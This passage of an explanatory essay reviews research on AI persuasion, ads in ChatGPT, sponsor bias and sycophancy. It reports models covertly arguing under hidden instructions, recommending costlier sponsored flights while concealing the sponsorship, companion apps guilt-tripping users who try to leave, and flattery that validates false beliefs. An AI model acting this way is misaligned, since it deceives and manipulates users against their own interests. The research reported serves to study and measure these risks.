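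Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models to persuade. They used 56,283 conversations to build a model that predicted how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. A chat model then drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted effect. Such methods raised persuasiveness by up to 51%. One small Llama model, of a size that can run on a laptop, went from shifting opinions by about 6 points to about 9, at least as much as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training models only to imitate successful conversations had no reliable effect. Commercial models gained much less, 0.63 points on average, perhaps because their draft replies were too similar to offer much choice.

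Instructions alone raised the effect by up to 27%. The best instruction told the model to supply facts and evidence. It moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Some techniques that political campaigners favour, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, did worse than that simple instruction.

Personalisation added only 0.43 points on average, even when the model had the person's age, gender, politics and reasons for their view. This counts against Rosenberg's forecast, which relies heavily on how much information the system has about its target. It doesn't refute him, because these models didn't have months of personal records or a view of the listener's face. Personal details may also matter more in shopping than in politics, because the same argument about taxes can persuade many kinds of people, while readers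 may differ widely in which novels they enjoy.

### Why facts persuade, and what happens to accuracy

The best predictor of a model's persuasiveness was information density, the number of checkable claims in a conversation. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. When instructed to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. At 0.30 points each, 15 extra claims would correspond to about 4.5 points more persuasion. Across all the study's conditions, information density accounted for 44% of the differences in persuasiveness.

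Giving people facts is the most respectable form of persuasion, but the models' claims became less accurate as they multiplied. When GPT-4o was instructed to use information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points. The model would make 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate, in the average condition. The listener would therefore hear about seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of one.

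The false claims don't seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A likelier explanation for the falsehoods is that a model pushed to make many claims runs short of true ones. Models may have less scope to persuade with many claims in a shop, because there are few facts to state about a product like a box of paper. Even so, the models in the eBook shop wrote longer descriptions for sponsored books than for other books.

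### Newer models

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven newer models on 19,145 people. They measured the share of people who supported each of two policies, a higher minimum wage and cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants. On tuition, the four models in the first experiment raised support by 20.3 percentage points on average, while a campaign video raised it by 13.5. An earlier study of an older Claude model in a similar setting had found no significant difference between AI and campaign advertising.

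Chen, Kalla and Le conclude that gains in general capability have made models substantially more persuasive. A comparison of their two experiments, held in August and November 2025, supports this only weakly. On the minimum wage, the persuasive effect rose from 11.7 points with GPT-4.1 to 14.5 with GPT-5, and from 15.9 to 16.7 between two versions of Claude, but fell from 14.1 to 13.6 between two versions of Gemini. The effect of Grok 4, which was tested in both experiments, fell from 12.7 to 10.7. The second experiment also tested arguments for both sides of the issue instead of one, so the change in design could explain differences of this size.

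Grok 4 also shows that a more capable model isn't always more persuasive. When it came out in July 2025, it scored about twice as high as OpenAI's o3 on a broad exam of expert knowledge, but it was the least persuasive model overall in both experiments.

The results also complicate the explanation based on information density. Instructions to use facts raised the effect of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 17.4 points to 20.3, but cut that of GPT-5 from 20.4 to 11.0. Without those instructions, GPT-5 often urged people to do something, such as sign a petition, and opinions changed more in conversations with such appeals. This association has the same weakness as the one between hedging and sales in the eBook shop, since the models may have made their appeals mainly to people who were already changing their minds.

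### Against champions and canvassers

Comparing AI models with skilled people helps show how strong these effects are. In *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran 18,978 typed conversations in which leading AI models or human persuaders tried to change people's minds. The listeners did not know whether they were talking to an AI or a person.

The strongest human team consisted of 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions. They chose the issues for the contest, spent about eight paid hours on research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, 4.6 points less than the AI models did. Forty-three of them then returned for coaching, where they could practise against the AI, read its instructions and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. After coaching, they moved opinion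 by 9.7 points. That improvement could be due to chance, and the AI was still more persuasive.

The AI lost its lead only when the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as a debater. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI normally produced 294 words in under a second. Under the restriction, it exactly tied with the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. So the AI was about as good as a champion word for word, and won by saying more. Typed chat suits the AI, and the same debaters might do better face to face.

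Listeners were poor judges of accuracy. Whether they thought a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

In the last experiment, each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The human persuaders, 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years, increased the average donation by 6.6 pence. Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence, about three times as much. Because participants were giving up real money, this result makes it harder to dismiss the others as only a change in what people tick on a form.

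Most of the influence wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed the debate listeners again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on a new decision about donating. This fading is a problem for a political campaign that starts early, but much less so for a seller, whose customers have usually paid by then.

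### Eight weeks of hidden argument

All of these conversations were short, and their purpose was to persuade. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something much closer to unnoticed influence. They built a general assistant with web search, voice and file uploads, and recruited registered voters in three US states to use it. It ran on DeepSeek V3.2 or, if the user preferred, Claude Sonnet 5.

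Everyone used an ordinary version of the assistant for the first four weeks, to get familiar with it. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 people. For eight weeks, 1,422 of them used an assistant with a hidden instruction to argue against the user's existing view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. It could do so at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only when the subject fitted naturally, such as in a chat about jobs or taxes. The others kept the ordinary version, and at the end 632 of them had one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

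Eight weeks of hidden argument moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point (uncertainty range −1.6 to 3.7), while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a finer scale that combined three questions, the effect of the hidden argument was 0.034 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely people's answers vary), only just distinguishable from zero, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation.

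The covert version might have had a weak effect because it was hidden, because it was diluted or because people resisted it. Concealment can't be the whole explanation, since a hidden aim can evidently have some influence when people are discussing the subject. In a pilot study, the same assistant had a hidden instruction to defend social media, and the researchers paid people to discuss that subject with it. Compared with a balanced version, it moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, five times the covert version's effect on opinions about basic income.

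Dilution explains more of the gap between the covert assistant and the open conversation. Forty per cent of the people with the covert assistant never saw it mention basic income, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to create openings. Among those who answered the final survey, the hidden instruction raised the share who ever heard an argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. If the instruction had no effect on anyone else, dividing the overall effect of 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 on the people it reached. That is twice the overall effect but a fifth of the open conversation's. When the covert assistant did argue, it also wrote less, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

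There is less sign of resistance. People with the covert assistant rated it 0.13 points higher on a five-point scale for trying to persuade them, and were slightly less willing to keep using it. But they trusted it as much as the others did and sent about as many messages. The open chatbot's intentions were far more obvious, yet it influenced people ten times as much. Similarly, labels telling shoppers about the promotion in the eBook shop did little to reduce its effect.

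Timing also makes the contrast look larger than it is. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation right after it ended, while many people had last seen the covert argument days or weeks before they were surveyed. In the levers study, only 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. If the 21 points faded at the same rate, 8 or 9 would be left. Velez and colleagues had planned a second survey four weeks later that would have tested this, but they dropped it because the covert effect was so small.

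The weekly surveys showed no build-up of influence with longer contact over the eight weeks. People whose earlier chats had offered the most openings to raise the subject were no more affected than those whose chats had offered the fewest. This is only weak evidence against a cumulative effect. People with the most openings heard an average of 1.87 persuasive arguments, compared with 0.78 for those with the fewest, and the experiment could easily have missed the effect of about one extra argument in eight weeks.

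### Who raises the subject?

One objection to all these persuasion experiments is that few people will hold a long political argument with a chatbot unless they are paid to. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. Most experiments guarantee the first step, but in ordinary use it is the harder one. On the platform that Velez and colleagues built, immigration came up in 0.3% of conversations and abortion in 0.04%.

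In the eight-week experiment, people with the covert assistant held about 65 conversations each, and it found a way to mention basic income in only 3.4% of them. For politics, this gives little support to the usual reply that nobody has to lure people into a debate because they already consult assistants every day for other reasons. A company could tell its assistant to push harder, but users would then be more likely to notice and leave.

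The reply is much stronger for commerce. Someone who asks an assistant which running shoes to buy has raised the subject herself, so the assistant doesn't have to work it into a conversation about something else. She wants a detailed answer and may act on it within minutes, and it doesn't matter to the seller if her enthusiasm later fades. Each time an office manager asks which paper supplier to use, the assistant has a similar opportunity to influence the choice. The 1-point shift is therefore a poor guide to how much a sales instruction could influence shoppers, just as the eBook results are a poor guide to elections.

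None of these experiments followed shoppers through repeated purchases. People could learn to distrust an assistant after disappointing purchases, or stop checking its advice after months of good recommendations. In the first month of the basic income study, average trust in the assistant rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5. The hidden arguments later had an effect of 0.060 standard deviations on people who trusted the assistant and 0.021 on those who didn't, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

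## Whose interests do the assistants now on sale serve?

In the shopping experiments, researchers told a model to sell products, but they weren't acting for a real seller. An AI company has a reason to give its assistant the same instruction if someone pays the company for the sales. The divergence premise therefore depends partly on how AI companies make money, which changed in 2026.

In May 2024, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called advertising combined with AI "uniquely unsettling" and a "last resort" (Deda, 2026, *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries*). OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. It added Canada, Australia and New Zealand in April, the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea in June, and the European Union on 24 August. By October, OpenAI said, more than 100,000 advertisers used its ad platform, up from 20,000 in late August,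 and it was available in 83 countries (The Information, *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*).

The motive for advertising is the cost of free users. Maximilian Kaiser and Christian Schulze estimate that running the model for one free user costs about $5 a year, while advertising brings in about $1 (working paper summarised in Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads*). OpenAI's projections imply that it will earn about $40 per free user in 2030.

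### How ChatGPT chooses an ad

Ads go to people on the free plan and on Go, the cheapest paid plan. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a guide for advertisers, people on the Plus, Pro and Business plans see none, and neither do accounts that the company identifies as belonging to under-18s. An ad reaches the screen in five steps:

1. The advertiser writes a title and a short text, links them to a web page, and adds "context hints" about the conversations the ad would suit. It bids a price per thousand views or per click.
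2. When someone uses ChatGPT, a language model works out what the person wants, taking several turns of the conversation into account.
3. The system runs an auction among the ads that fit.
4. The winning ad appears on a labelled card below the answer.
5. OpenAI charges the advertiser for the view or the click and reports only totals.

Osmundson (2026) describes the second step in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*. Qiu and Mei (2026) describe the auction as second-price and weighted by relevance in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*. In the textbook version, the system multiplies each bid by a relevance score, and the winner pays just enough to beat the runner-up.

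Suppose someone asks for cheap paper for a small office. Alder bids $3 per click and has a relevance score of 0.4, for a weighted bid of 1.2. Birch bids $2 and has a score of 0.9, for a weighted bid of 1.8. Birch wins and pays 1.2 ÷ 0.9 = $1.33 per click. The weighting helps the user because an advertiser with an unsuitable product has to bid much more to win. But relevance measures how well the ad fits the conversation, and none of the inputs Qiu and Mei list, such as the ad's text and the page it links to, measures whether the office paper is good value.

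OpenAI chooses ads in ChatGPT using the conversation and, if the user has left personalisation on, some signals from the rest of their activity there, which can include past chats. The news site 404 Media found by running its own ads that advertisers can also upload lists of email addresses or phone numbers. According to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ads Can Target Users by Email, Phone Number and Android ID* (2026), OpenAI replied that an advertiser needs at least 25,000 matched users to target a list and can't see who matched.

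OpenAI promises that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. Its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* also says that advertisers have no access to chats or memories, and that ads may not appear near topics such as health, mental health or politics. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, counted four changes to the ad rules between March and August. Some health and finance companies may now advertise, though still not beside a conversation about someone's health. OpenAI's *Expanding access to AI with ChatGPT ads* says the company will explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with users. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI is running a mature advertising operation just 6 months after launch* reports that OpenAI tested one in July, an ad that opens a chat with the advertiser's own agent when clicked.

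### What the rivals do

Qiu and Mei compared the companies' published policies as they stood in May 2026.

| Assistant | Paid content | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Labelled ads on the free and Go plans | Below the answer |
| Microsoft Copilot | Ads chosen from the whole session | Below the answer, with a line linking the ad to the conversation |
| Google AI Overviews | Ads from ordinary search and shopping campaigns | Above, below or, in some markets, within the AI summary |
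| Meta AI | No disclosed paid placement in the chat | Chats may shape the ads people see on Meta's other platforms |
| Perplexity | Product cards, but no paid places among them | In the chat |
| Claude | None | – |

Microsoft and Google come closest to mixing ads with answers. When Copilot explains why an ad fits the conversation, it openly writes on the sponsor's behalf. Meta doesn't need ads in the chat, since someone who asks its assistant about hiking boots can later see ads for boots on Instagram. Qiu and Mei found no publicly documented product in which advertisers bid for a place in the text of the answer. Researchers have already designed such auctions, including some that sell influence over individual words.

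Anthropic says that Claude will stay free of ads, that advertisers will not influence its responses, and that it will not include product placements nobody asked for. The consultancy Forrester doubts that this will last, and its *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* argues that Anthropic could build an audience on an ad-free product and then reverse course, as Altman did. That is a guess from one precedent, but a company can change such a policy. Even without ads, a company that relies on subscriptions profits when users like what they hear, and GPT-4o became sycophantic ten months before ChatGPT carried its first ad.

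### Who sees the ads

Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa published the first large audit of ads in ChatGPT, *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, on 5 August 2026. Three of them later wrote about it for the Brookings Institution in *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026). According to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, the researchers created 91 accounts that imitated people from neighbourhoods with different incomes and racial make-up. They put 335 prompts to ChatGPT in more than 127,000 conversations and collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers, or fewer than three ads per hundred conversations.

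Retailers and companies in the information sector accounted for about 57% of the ads. Most ads promoted a company rather than a particular product, so they are less able to influence a choice between two items.

Accounts from poorer neighbourhoods were more likely to get ads. The odds of seeing one fell by about 2% for every extra $1,000 of median household income, which compounds to about 18% over a difference of $10,000. The researchers found no clear relationship with race, but they caution that their sample was too small to rule one out. They can't say why income mattered. Advertisers may have aimed at poorer areas, or the simulated users may have talked about different things. Either way, the pattern adds to the effect of subscription prices, since people who can afford Plus or Pro already avoid the ads.

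Ads are much more common when people are shopping. The marketing software company SE Ranking, for which Deda wrote, gave ChatGPT 50,006 commercial prompts in 20 product categories in the United States and got an ad on about a quarter of them. Ads appear about as often in AI Mode, Google's conversational search, according to *ChatGPT shows adverts for a quarter of commercial search queries* (Kitson, 2026). About one ad in seven was for the wrong topic. An ad system that makes such mistakes is some way from the finely tuned persuader Rosenberg forecasts.

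### What models do when the operator drops a hint

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 23 models, acting as assistants on a flight-booking site, would resist a company's request to favor sponsors. The researchers used each model's standing instructions to suggest that it give priority to a few airlines that paid the site a commission. They worded this as a suggestion to see what the model would do when left some choice. When the user asked for a recommendation, the model had two flights to choose from, and the sponsored one cost roughly twice as much.

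Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. Rewording the suggestion made no measurable difference.

The models treated users differently according to how rich they seemed. On average they recommended the expensive flight to 64% of users whose messages suggested a well-paid job and to 49% of those who seemed poor. (The paper gives two figures for Gemini 3 Pro with poorer users, 27% and 0%. The model's overall average fits the lower one.) To separate the motives, Wu and colleagues told the models the user's wealth and the site's commission, and fitted this equation to their choices:

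P(sponsored) = σ(α + β(c₁ − c₂)/w + γrc₂)

Here c₁ is the price of the cheaper flight, c₂ the price of the sponsored one, w the user's wealth and r the commission rate. The function σ turns any number into a probability. A large α means that the model favours the sponsor whatever the circumstances. A large β means that its choice depends strongly on the extra cost to the user relative to their wealth, and a large γ means that its choice depends strongly on the company's commission. With flights at $600 and $1,300, the extra $700 is 14% of the wealth of someone with $5,000 but 0.35% for someone with $200,000.

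Most models were sensitive to the user's wealth, and fewer to the size of the commission. They follow the operator's hint unless it would hurt the user too much, rather than pushing harder for a larger commission. The aim that differs from the user's comes from the operator, and how far it affects the user depends on the model.

In other tests, the user had already chosen an airline that wasn't a sponsor. GPT-5.1 still brought up a sponsored flight in 81–94% of cases, depending on the set-up, and Grok 4.1 Fast did so every time. The researchers detected no false statements about the flights. But when models mentioned a sponsored flight, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average, and left out the flight's price 21% of the time. As in the eBook shop, a check for false statements would miss this behaviour.

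No model favoured the user in every test. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never described the sponsored flight more favourably than the user's own choice, but it concealed the sponsorship at least 95% of the time. When users asked for help with a maths problem, GPT-5.1 solved it without mentioning a sponsored study service, whereas Claude added an advertisement in 25% of its answers. When a user in financial trouble asked for advice, Claude recommended a sponsored payday lender in at most 1% of cases, while every other model tested did so in at least 60%. The models had instructions to promote these lenders only when it was necessary for the user's benefit.

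An operator can't rely on instructions alone to get fair advice from a model. When told to act only in the customer's interest, many models recommended the expensive flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended it more, in some cases over 90% of the time.

### A replication

In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the tests on ten open models and on two of the original 23, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The sponsored flight cost $1,200–1,500 and the other $500–700. The open models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time on average (range 17% to 81%), and the two OpenAI models did so 53% of the time. Only three of the twelve models recommended it more than half the time, a lower share than Wu and colleagues found, though most of the models were different.

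Their main correction is that the result depends heavily on which language model judges whether each reply recommends the sponsored flight. GPT-4o judged that 47% of the open models' replies did, while a second model put the rate for the same replies at 65% and a third at 71%. Counting how many models exceed 50% is therefore risky. The evidence that models often follow the hint is much stronger than the evidence for the figure of 18 out of 23.

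Small technical choices mattered even more. In the replication's first version, one judge used up its word allowance on hidden reasoning and returned no verdict, which cut the rate to 4.7%. In another test, the judge could read the private reasoning of the model it was judging and counted the word "sponsor" there as disclosure to the user, so concealment appeared to be 3%. Some models also put their answers in a field that the software didn't read. Maier and colleagues made and fixed these mistakes. Wu and colleagues may not have made the same ones, but their paper doesn't describe its method in enough detail to check.

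Maier and colleagues report a baseline α of 0.81 for GPT-3.5 Turbo in their replication, close to the original 0.86, but the two numbers may be on different scales. On the replication's scale, 0.81 means a probability of about 69%. The original values for all the models lie between 0 and 1, which suggests that they are already probabilities, in which case the match is a coincidence. The raw recommendation rates are stronger confirmation. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate changed by at most 7 percentage points when the commission rose from 1% to 20%, but it increased by about 80 points when the user's wealth rose from $500 to $200,000.

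The payday loan result was also replicated. The open models promoted the lenders in 958 of 1,000 trials, and the OpenAI models did so in all 200. But the software counted any reply containing a phrase such as "payday loan" as promotion, so it would also have counted a warning against such loans. Maier and colleagues estimated this error rate at below 2% after reading 30 replies, which is too few to establish so low a rate.

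All of these models were following instructions that researchers had written. Travel sites and shops already run assistants that recommend products, and many of these businesses earn more from some sales than from others. Their customers can't read the assistants' standing instructions to check for a similar hint.

### Keeping people talking

Companies can also profit from holding users' attention without selling them a particular product. Longer conversations leave room for more ads, and subscribers who feel attached to an app are less likely to cancel. The clearest evidence comes from companion apps, which offer a simulated friend or partner. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and two colleagues examined how six popular apps responded to 1,200 goodbyes. About 37% of the responses used emotional pressure to keep the user from leaving. The apps tried to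 make users feel guilty for going so soon, hinted at a secret or photo they would miss, or described the character grabbing the user's arm.

Unlike in the shopping experiments, the researchers hadn't told the apps to do any of this. The evidence doesn't show that the companies had, either. Training on engagement could produce such replies, and so could the romantic fiction in a model's training data. One of the six apps, which is designed for wellbeing, never used these tactics, so they are avoidable.

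De Freitas and colleagues then tested the tactics on about 3,300 American adults in controlled chats. The most effective ones increased people's activity in the chat after they said goodbye by up to 14 times. The increase was so large partly because people have little reason to answer an ordinary goodbye. People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment, so time spent in the app was a poor measure of how well it served them.

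The tactics could also hurt the company, because people who noticed the pressure were more inclined to quit the app and speak badly of it, especially when the character sounded needy or controlling. Market pressure may therefore curb the crudest appeals, but it does less to curb teasing hints, which keep people in the chat without annoying them as much.

### Do the ads work?

So far, ChatGPT's ads don't seem very persuasive. In the data that Kaiser and Schulze analysed, a visit from a ChatGPT ad in the United States earned a shop $0.89, compared with $2.45 for a visit from a Google search ad. To match search advertising's rate of return, an advertiser could pay about $0.26 per click, but the largest account whose costs are public paid $1.72, more than six times as much. OpenAI's own examples are more favourable and include a shop that earned three times what it spent, but OpenAI chose which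 examples to publish.

The ads may have more influence than the low sales per visit suggest, because someone who clicks on an ad in ChatGPT may be earlier in deciding what to buy than someone who types a product's name into Google, and may buy later by another route. Still, the figures are what one would expect if a card below the answer works like an ordinary ad. They also fit the eBook experiment, in which a neutral assistant sold only a few more sponsored books than a search page did, and sales rose sharply only when the model itself tried to persuade shoppers.

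This result counts against the divergence premise in that it suggests the present ad format does little harm, but it also gives OpenAI a financial reason to move advertising closer to the answer. Rijo calls this the obvious fix and notes that the company could lose its users' trust as a result. The ads may already have done the company some harm. After they arrived in a country, ChatGPT's unpaid referrals to shops fell by an estimated 6–8% relative to the European Union, which had no ads during the study. People may have used ChatGPT less for shopping, or they may have clicked on ads instead of unpaid links. The visitors who still came through unpaid links bought as often as before, so there is no sign that those links had become less useful.

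### Has anyone tested the separation?

Lurie and colleagues found that ads were clearly separate from the answers on the screen, which confirms what OpenAI says about layout. OpenAI's more important promise is that money doesn't affect the wording of the answer, and SE Ranking's data come closer to testing that. According to Search Engine Land, just 3.63% of advertisers also appeared among the sources for the answer that their ad accompanied, and the advertiser's brand came up in 4.44% of responses. Search Engine Land concludes that buying an ad doesn't seem to make a brand much more likely to appear in the answer.

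The figures don't support that conclusion, because they don't show how often the same brands would have appeared without the ads. If the brands usually appeared in 2% of responses, 4.44% would be a large increase. The figures do show a limit on one blatant form of influence, since more than 95% of responses would have no paid mentions even if advertisers had bought every mention. But an answer can also help a sponsor by describing a rival in one dull sentence, and a count of brand names would miss that.

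A proper test would ask ChatGPT the same shopping questions many times before and after a company starts to advertise, and compare how the answers describe the company and its competitors. Researchers could also ask these questions on Plus or Pro accounts, which carry no ads. Neither SE Ranking nor Lurie and colleagues made this comparison. So there is no public evidence here of paid influence in ChatGPT's answers, but this is only weak evidence that there is none, because the audits weren't designed to find it.

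Outsiders can see much of what happens around the answers by counting ads, reading labels, measuring sales and recording the data that leave a user's browser. In *Tracking Conversations*, Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) recorded these data for 20 chatbots after typing "pregnancy test near me" into each. Seventeen sent information to at least one outside company, and three sent readable text from the conversation to a Microsoft analytics service. This method cannot follow the data after they reach the chatbot company's own servers.

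The instructions and rewards that shape an answer are also on those servers. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that without access to the training data or process, users can't check whether someone has adjusted the responses to favour a product. Advertisers can't check either, because OpenAI doesn't show them the conversations that triggered their ads.

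The before-and-after test would detect a change in how an assistant treats a sponsor if the change came on the day the sponsor started paying. It could miss bias that built up over several updates because the company trained its model on sales or clicks. That bias could also reach the ad-free accounts, which would leave researchers without an unaffected version for comparison.

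## How often does AI distort people's judgement in ordinary use?

The audits of ChatGPT looked for influence that advertisers had paid for, but an assistant with no sponsor can also distort a person's judgement, for instance by confirming a groundless suspicion about a colleague. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) was the first large-scale attempt to measure how often this happens. It analysed about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chat site. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic.

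To protect privacy, the researchers did not read the conversations in this sample. A small model discarded the 93% that seemed irrelevant, such as ordinary coding help. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the remaining 110,000 for three kinds of distortion, scoring each kind as none, mild, moderate or severe. Software grouped similar conversations and summarised each group, and the researchers worked from the summaries and the totals.

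### Beliefs, values and actions

In its summary of the study, Anthropic gives the example of someone deciding whether to quit her job. The assistant distorts her beliefs if it gives her a false idea of how well she would suit other roles. It distorts her value judgements if it leads her to put titles and pay above the creative work she really cares about. It distorts her actions if it drafts a cover letter that stresses qualifications she isn't confident in, and she sends it as written.

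A transcript rarely shows what a person truly values or what they did afterwards. Sharma and colleagues therefore mostly measured potential, meaning whether a conversation was of a kind that could distort judgement. They rated the potential for distorted beliefs as severe if, for example, the assistant confirmed a delusion. For value judgements, a severe rating required the user to rely systematically on the assistant to tell right from wrong. For actions, it required the user to hand over many decisions in different areas of life.

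| What the assistant may distort | Severe potential | Severe cases per ten million conversations | Conversations with signs of actual distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 1,300 | 7,700 | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | 4,800 | None found |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | 1,700 | 0.018% |

If the same rates applied to an assistant that held ten million conversations a day, about 7,700 of them (10,000,000 ÷ 1,300) would have severe potential to distort beliefs. These rates are per conversation, so someone who had 400 conversations a year would have about a one in four chance of at least one such conversation if the risk were the same every time. The risk almost certainly varies, though, because it depends heavily on the topic and the user's state of mind.

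The last column counts conversations in which the user's words suggested that distortion had occurred. For example, a user might write "you've opened my eyes" after the assistant validated a conspiracy theory. Such signs appeared in about one in ten conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, and in about one in fifty with the same potential to distort actions. Sharma and colleagues think the true figures are higher, since people who act on bad advice may never return to say so.

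### Who is most at risk

About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, as did about 5% of those on health and on society and culture. The figure was below 1% for software development, which accounted for roughly 40% of conversations. The overall rates are low partly because people use Claude so much for programming.

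In a typical relationship conversation of this kind, the user gave their side of a quarrel, and the assistant called the partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" and wrote a message for the user to send. Some users sent it and came back to say "it wasn't me".

Four features of the user's situation were associated with higher risk. The most common was vulnerability, such as being in an acute personal crisis. Vulnerability was severe in about 1 in 300 conversations. The others were emotional attachment to the assistant (1 in 1,200), dependence on it for daily life (1 in 2,500) and treating it as an authority (1 in 3,900). Signs of actual distortion were most strongly associated with attachment and treating the assistant as an authority. These are correlations, and someone in a crisis may make bad decisions whether or not they use a chatbot.

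### Is it becoming more common?

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues studied the trend in about 560,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between October 2024 and November 2025. Moderate or severe potential became more common over that period, rising sharply around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. It also became more common within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics can't be the whole explanation.

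However, the people giving ratings may have changed. As models made fewer coding mistakes, fewer programmers may have complained, which would make emotional conversations a larger share of those rated. Users may also have become more willing to confide in the assistant. The trend is a reason to keep measuring, but it doesn't show that the average conversation became riskier.

More recent work suggests that developers can reduce at least the flattery. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked what to do in their own lives. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of them overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Sycophancy was twice as common when users pushed back against Claude's answer (18%) as when they didn't.

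Anthropic turned the patterns it found in relationship conversations into practice scenarios for training. It then tested the new model, Opus 4.7, by having it continue real conversations in which earlier models had flattered the user. Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in conversations about relationships. The two models differ in many other ways, so the practice scenarios may not explain the whole reduction.

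### Why users rate these conversations well

Users gave a thumbs-up to about 80% of the rated conversations. For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it got a thumbs-up more often than average. This makes sense for beliefs, because the most common mechanism was the assistant agreeing with what the user already thought.

Ratings were much worse when users appeared to have acted on the assistant's advice against their own values, but stayed above average when users had adopted a false belief. The definitions explain part of this difference. The classifier counted an action as distorted only if the user expressed regret, which made low ratings likely, while the evidence of a false belief was often the user's thanks. Even so, a company can't rely on complaints to find false beliefs that users still hold.

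*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) provides experimental evidence, which chat records can't. The study found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, discussing a personal dispute with a sycophantic model made people more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Participants still preferred the sycophantic model and trusted it more.

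Developers often train AI models with a reward based on people's ratings, using a "preference model". If people like answers that distort their judgement, the reward can favour those answers, much as approval ratings seem to have done in the GPT-4o update.

Sharma and colleagues tested whether a preference model built to reward helpful, honest and harmless answers also favours answers that distort people's judgement. They wrote 360 artificial conversations that invited a distorting reply, generated 32 answers to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used the preference model to select the highest-scoring answer from larger and larger sets. The share of distorting answers selected hardly changed as the sets grew. This suggests that training Claude Sonnet 4.5 on this reward would neither have taught it to distort people's judgement nor stopped it from doing so.

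### How true statements can mislead

A sycophantic assistant can do harm without saying anything false. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, a team based mainly at MIT, built a mathematical model of how this works. Their simulated user starts out undecided about a question such as whether vaccines are safe, and in the model they are. Each round of conversation has four steps:

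1. The user voices an opinion, at random but in proportion to her beliefs. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, there is a 70% chance that she says so.
2. The chatbot looks up two facts, such as the day's headlines. Since vaccines are safe, each headline has a 3/5 chance of being reassuring and a 2/5 chance of being alarming. If they were dangerous, the chances would be reversed.
3. The chatbot reports one headline. An impartial chatbot picks one at random, while a sycophantic one gives whichever answer best supports what the user just said, even if it has to make it up.
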